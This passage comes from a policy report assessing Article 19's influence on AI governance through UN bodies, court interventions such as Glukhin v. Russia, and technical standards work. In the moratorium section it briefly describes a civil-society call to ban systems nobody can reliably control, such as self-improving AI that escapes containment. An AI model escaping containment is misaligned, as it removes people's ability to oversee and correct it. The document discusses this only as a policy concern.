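Article 19's older method was to have a UN Special Rapporteur endorse its standards, as with the Johannesburg Principles. The Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression is still its most natural ally at the UN, and the two have close personal links.

David Kaye, an American law professor, held the post from 2014 to 2020 and wrote a report on AI and free expression for the General Assembly in 2018. The High Commissioner's 2021 report, in which the clause first appeared, draws on Kaye's report repeatedly, including for its definition of AI and its advice on auditing. Kaye became a trustee of Article 19 after leaving the UN, so his trusteeship can't explain what he wrote in 2018, though it does suggest that he and Article 19 already thought alike.

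His successor, Irene Khan, presented a report on AI and the digital sphere in June 2026. According to a summary by the Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ, 2026), she told the Human Rights Council that "AI has run amok" and called for human-rights impact assessments, more transparent algorithms and stronger safeguards against surveillance. Article 19 wants all of these, but so does almost every other digital-rights group, so the overlap is little evidence of its influence. The debate also showed that a rapporteur has little power to compel states, as China rejected several of the findings as misinformation and India complained of bias.

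CADE's *The Global Network Initiative urges UN Special Rapporteur* (2026) names Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez as the new rapporteur. He is almost certainly the Leopoldo Maldonado whom the Wilson Center's *Leopoldo Maldonado* lists as Article 19's regional director for Mexico and Central America. The biography describes a lawyer who spent years defending journalists and documenting attacks on them.

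This link could matter more than Kaye's, because Maldonado worked for Article 19 before taking the UN post. Its staff will know how he thinks and can probably reach him easily. That doesn't show that he will take their advice or that Article 19 had any part in his appointment, since free-expression law is a small field and people change jobs within it. If he endorses an Article 19 position, that will be weaker evidence of persuasion than an endorsement from someone with no ties to the group, because he may already have held the view, as hostile governments will probably point out.

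### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The two bodies promised in the Compact gave Article 19 another chance to influence an institution's design early. In February 2025, Oosterlinck asked in *Informal consultations with stakeholders* for a panel that would be free of political influence, include human-rights experts and cover human-rights risks. She wanted the panel to report to the Global Dialogue, the new forum where governments and others discuss AI rules. She also wanted both bodies to examine the control that a few companies have over computing power, data and expertise.

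The General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and it presents its findings at the Dialogue. This matches a good part of Article 19's request, but independence and a link between the two bodies were fairly obvious features that many others also wanted. Article 19 got half of what it asked for on human rights, since the Dialogue's mandate mentions them and the panel's does not, as Oosterlinck noted that October.

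She then asked the Secretary-General to propose human-rights experts as members. His list included Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, who is at least close to being one. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States, which had led the consensus on AI less than two years earlier, voted against.

Article 19's procedural requests seem to have been less successful. In February 2025 it asked the UN to stream the states' consultations online. In March 2026 Oosterlinck, in *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, asked for this again, along with virtual participation in the Dialogue. She also proposed a standing advisory group and a permanent agenda item on human rights and gender equality. The resolution that created the Dialogue already lists human rights among its themes, but this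 doesn't guarantee them time on the agenda.

That agenda had plenty of competition. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an approach to AI led by the Global South. It put development and environmental limits alongside human rights.

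### The call to halt frontier AI

Some of Article 19's allies now want much more than any of these UN texts contain. On 29 September 2026, a group of charities called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports over 60 supporters.

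Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) calls on governments to stop the development, financing and sale of such models and begin negotiating a binding treaty. The halt would last until several conditions were met, including independent testing before release, legal liability for executives, and a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improving AI that escapes containment.

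Article 19 belongs to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, but members signed the call for a moratorium separately, so membership doesn't make Article 19 a signatory. Article 19 has taken a different approach in its statements to the UN. In October 2025 Oosterlinck recommended considering AI technologies individually because their uses and effects differ, whereas the moratorium would stop a whole class of models because of what they might be able to do. Human-rights law is well suited to judging a camera in a classroom, but it gives much less guidance on a model whose main danger is that its makers could lose control of it. Article 19 would need an argument beyond the treaties to say when work on such a model should stop.

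## Court interventions and technical standards

A court can order a government to act, which no UN resolution can do. Article 19 tries to influence courts mainly through third-party interventions, which are written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case (US courts call them amicus briefs). It also takes part in bodies where engineers write technical standards, because companies often build their products to those standards long before a judge sees the products.

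A group needs a senior judge's permission to intervene at the European Court of Human Rights. It tells the judges about international standards, the law in other countries and the effects a ruling might have on people outside the case, but it isn't supposed to argue about the facts or say who should win. The judges can adopt or ignore its arguments, and they don't have to say which they did.

A favourable result is weak evidence of the intervener's influence, since the same side might have won anyway. A better method is to compare the brief with the court's reasoning and look for an argument or source that the judges could not easily have got from the parties or their own research. A citation of the brief in the reasoning would be stronger evidence still. Arguments the judges rejected or passed over also matter, because they show where the brief failed to persuade.

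### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a station a week after his protest. He said officers told him that facial-recognition cameras had picked him out. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

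Article 19 intervened in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, describes the judgment as the Court's first on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and his right to private life.

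The judges first had to decide whether the police had used facial recognition at all. Russian law didn't require officers to record its use, so Glukhin couldn't prove it. The judges accepted his account because nobody had offered another explanation for such a quick identification and the government had not denied using the technology. If they had required direct proof, a police force could defeat most such claims by keeping no records.

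The judges had "strong doubts" that Russian law was precise enough, since it seemed to allow biometric processing in connection with any court proceedings. But they decided the case on necessity. They held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that one man's peaceful protest without the required paperwork fell far short of providing it.

Article 19's *Third-Party Intervention* (2022) overlaps with much of this reasoning, but the judges had other sources for nearly all of it.

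| Article 19's argument | What the judges did with it | Where else they could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition deters people from protesting | Agreed that it could | A 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which they quoted at length |
| Laws give police vague exceptions | Had strong doubts about Russia's law | Glukhin's own lawyers |
| Any use must pass a strict test of necessity | Applied a strict test | The Court's earlier cases and Council of Europe guidelines |
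| Indiscriminate scanning of public spaces should never be allowed | Declined to rule on the technology in general | EU data-protection authorities, which had called for a ban |
| People have a right to anonymity, and the software makes more mistakes with some groups | Did not address either point in their reasoning | The UN report covered the loss of anonymity at protests |

The judgment summarises the brief in one paragraph and doesn't mention it again in the reasoning on private life. The most telling source is the UN report, which recommends never using facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters. Article 19 had not cited it, so the judges or their staff evidently did their own research.

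The strongest evidence that Article 19 influenced the Court involves the Council of Europe's 2021 guidelines on facial recognition. Article 19 relied on them, and the judges referred to them when they called the police's methods "particularly intrusive". But the Court belongs to the Council of Europe, so it probably didn't need Article 19 to point them out. Article 19 also overstated the guidelines when it told the Court that they call for prohibitions on uses such as live recognition in public places. The passage the judges quote calls for democratic debate and "the possibility of a moratorium".

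Article 19 was more cautious in court than in its campaigns for a ban. In its brief, it mostly asked for safeguards, and it ruled out only indiscriminate use entirely. That was sensible, given that the judges wouldn't consider even the wider question of indiscriminate use. Russia had stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022 and never answered the brief, so nobody tested Article 19's arguments.

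### What the ruling can change

Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022. The Court could still hear the case because the events happened before that date, and it ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages plus costs. But by the time of the ruling, Russia had passed a law under which its authorities would not enforce the Court's new judgments. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition in 2022, and there is little reason to think the ruling will affect how the police use them.

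Its value is as a precedent in the countries that remain, and British litigation shows how easily a government can avoid its strongest part. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the London police's policy on live facial recognition in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer whom officers had stopped after the software confused him with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Britain's equality regulator intervened, but Article 19 did not.

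The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, especially over where to put the cameras. They did not argue that the scanning was unnecessary or disproportionate, the ground on which Glukhin had won. The judges found the policy clear enough. For example, it lets officers send cameras to a crime hotspot only if the crime rate there, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police district.

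Holgate and Farbey also considered the technology less intrusive than phone tapping. That sounds far from the Strasbourg judges' language, but the two cases also had different facts. Moscow's police tracked down one man for protesting, while the London system immediately deletes the data of anyone who doesn't match its watchlist. Still, the London watchlists held about 10,000 to 17,000 names, so the police were looking for many more people than a few dangerous fugitives.

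Winning on the first part of the three-part test, a clear basis in law, may produce better rules without reducing facial recognition scanning. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policies didn't make clear who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. Article 19 cited that ruling in its Glukhin brief. The London police later adopted a policy that specified both, and it survived a legal challenge.

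The London policy tells officers to consider whether cameras will deter people from lawful protest. This is one of Article 19's main arguments, though many others have made it. Page (2026) reports in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that Thompson intends to appeal, and points out that the judges did not examine whether the police needed the technology. A case that raises that question would be a much better test of Glukhin and a better use of an Article 19 brief.

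### Poland and the United States

*Pietrzak v. Poland* (2024) is about secret surveillance, not AI. A lawyer and four campaigners challenged Polish laws on intercepting communications and storing records of them. They couldn't show that anyone had watched them, but the European Court of Human Rights let them challenge the laws themselves, because people under secret surveillance usually don't know about it. The same reasoning could help people who suspect that an AI system has flagged them.

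Article 19, which had intervened in 2020, describes the result as a ruling against Poland's Anti-Terrorism Act, but the Court also found violations in the ordinary rules on secret surveillance and in the general storage of communications data. Unlike Russia, Poland is still bound by the Convention, so the ruling has a real chance of changing practice. But the Court had ruled against Russia's phone-tapping regime on similar grounds in 2015, and the judges could have reached most of their conclusions from its earlier cases.

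The trustees' boldest claim about a court is that Article 19 "played a pivotal role" in two US Supreme Court cases in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both. Article 19 and its partners submitted an amicus brief arguing that the laws violated the First Amendment and international free-speech standards. The trustees say the Court then "safeguarded digital rights and set global standards for free speech online".

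The Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional. All nine justices agreed to set aside the lower courts' judgments and send both cases back, because those courts had looked mainly at the largest platforms' feeds and not at everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages. A majority added guidance that favoured the platforms, saying that choosing and arranging posts for a main feed is protected expression and that Texas could not interfere just to get a different balance of views.

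This guidance is consistent with Article 19's position, as is the majority's remark that governments can use competition law to protect access to information. But the majority reasoned from American cases about newspapers and parades, not from international standards. Dozens of other groups filed briefs, and NetChoice's own lawyers argued the First Amendment point at length, so "pivotal" overstates the role of one brief. The ruling also does not set a global standard, because it interprets the US Constitution.

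The cases also left open the question that matters most for AI, which is when a platform's use of algorithms counts as its own expression. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without any content rules set by the platform. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful is still making an expressive choice.

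Article 19 has since supported a Dutch case about algorithmic feeds. Its *Statement of support for summary proceedings against Meta by Bits of Freedom* (2025) backed a digital-rights group that accused Meta of making feeds not based on profiling hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and impossible to keep as the default. The claim relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give users a lasting choice, and Meta appealed. Article 19 addressed its letter to Bits of Freedom, not to the judge, so it was public support for a claimant rather than an intervention. Article 19 did make a submission in another case under the same law, described in its *EU Court of Justice*, but that case concerns whether the pornography site Stripchat is large enough to face the strictest duties.

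### Questions for internet engineers

Technical standards matter because laws leave many decisions to them. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but somebody has to decide how to measure accuracy. The London police's software raises an alert when the similarity score for two faces reaches a pre-set threshold. With a lower threshold, police find more wanted people but also pursue more innocent ones. Engineers and police managers have usually made that trade-off by the time a court considers the policy.

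Article 19 has worked longest on this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data. Niels ten Oever, then at Article 19, and Corinne Cath of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote RFC 8280 (2017), one of the internet's technical documents, which are called RFCs. They interviewed engineers and studied existing protocols to work out which technical features affect which rights, then turned the results into questions for designers. RFC 9620 (2024), by Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever, updates the questions.

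One question in RFC 8280 is whether a protocol introduces or reuses identifiers that someone could associate with a person. An early design for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, built part of each address from a permanent number in the device's hardware, so an observer could recognise the same laptop at home, at work and at a political meeting. Engineers devised temporary, random addresses to prevent this in 2001, long before RFC 8280. This suggests that engineers can fix some of these problems without a human-rights guide. The guide is meant to make them ask about such problems before a design spreads.

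RFC 9620, the 2024 guidelines on human rights in internet protocols, is a product of the Internet Research Task Force, which studies longer-term questions. Article 19 credits six years of its advocacy for the guidelines and incorrectly says that the IETF, a sister body, published them. They represent the consensus of one research group and are not a candidate for any level of internet standard, so nobody has to follow them. Every RFC is required to discuss security, but not human rights.

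Volunteers from the research group have used the questions to review other people's drafts, although designers can ignore the reviews. RFC 9620 says that its methods are still being tested, and the trustees don't name a protocol that changed because of them. Article 19's contribution to the text is much easier to prove than its contribution to any of the court cases, because one of its employees co-wrote the original, but the text's effect on practice is harder to find.

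### AI standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, is more directly connected with surveillance. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing facial-recognition standards there. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so the wording can affect what their police buy. After what it calls a decade of advocacy, Article 19 represented civil society on a panel at the ITU's main standards assembly in October 2024. This counts as access, the lowest of the four levels of result, and is a small achievement for ten years of work.

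Article 19 says it has also promoted human rights at the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets the Wi-Fi standards and has written others on the ethics of AI. Its trustees' list of digital achievements for 2024 includes nothing from the IEEE. The list does include results from other standards bodies, but none of them is an AI standard.

Standards matter more in Europe because a product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching duties in the AI Act. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee on AI. Companies can in theory ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, but most will follow them because that is cheaper and safer. The committee therefore decides much of what the law requires in practice. Article 19 objected to this approach when the Commission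 first proposed the Act.

Article 19 argued that standards committees consist largely of technical specialists who know little about human rights, and that business interests have too much power in them. A single standard can take two years or more, and taking part requires staff time, travel and membership fees. The European Parliament can't veto the finished standard. Article 19 also doubted that one standard could suit every place. A credit-scoring system, for example, has to take account of past discrimination and access to credit, which differ between Denmark and Bulgaria.

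EU law provides funding for organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses to take part in standards work, but it gives human-rights groups no equivalent place. National standards bodies cast the final votes. Article 19's trustees mention the IETF and the ITU in their 2024 report on digital work but not the CEN-CENELEC committee, so if Article 19 takes part in that committee, it did not claim a result there that year.

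The standards are late. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October. The delay was a main reason the AI omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, and it has given rights groups more time to comment than planned.

It is not obvious that rights experts should join technical standards committees. A committee can decide how to test a facial-recognition system but has no authority over whether police use it to scan a protest. A rights expert who joins may spend years improving the tests for a product that Article 19 wants to ban, and companies can then point to that expert's presence as a sign of approval. Article 19 itself criticizes the committees as dominated by business interests, and if that is right, adding one more critic won't change much.

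The tests still matter to people whom the law has failed to protect with a ban. If a standard lets a vendor report a single error rate for everyone, a system could pass while wrongly flagging Black people far more often than white people. Requiring separate error rates for each group would expose this, and a rights expert could argue for that requirement without accepting that the police should use the system. The requirement seems worth having, but the expert would have to follow the drafts closely for years. Because its law and policy team is so small, Article 19 would probably do better to support a specialist group already on the committee than to send its own staff.
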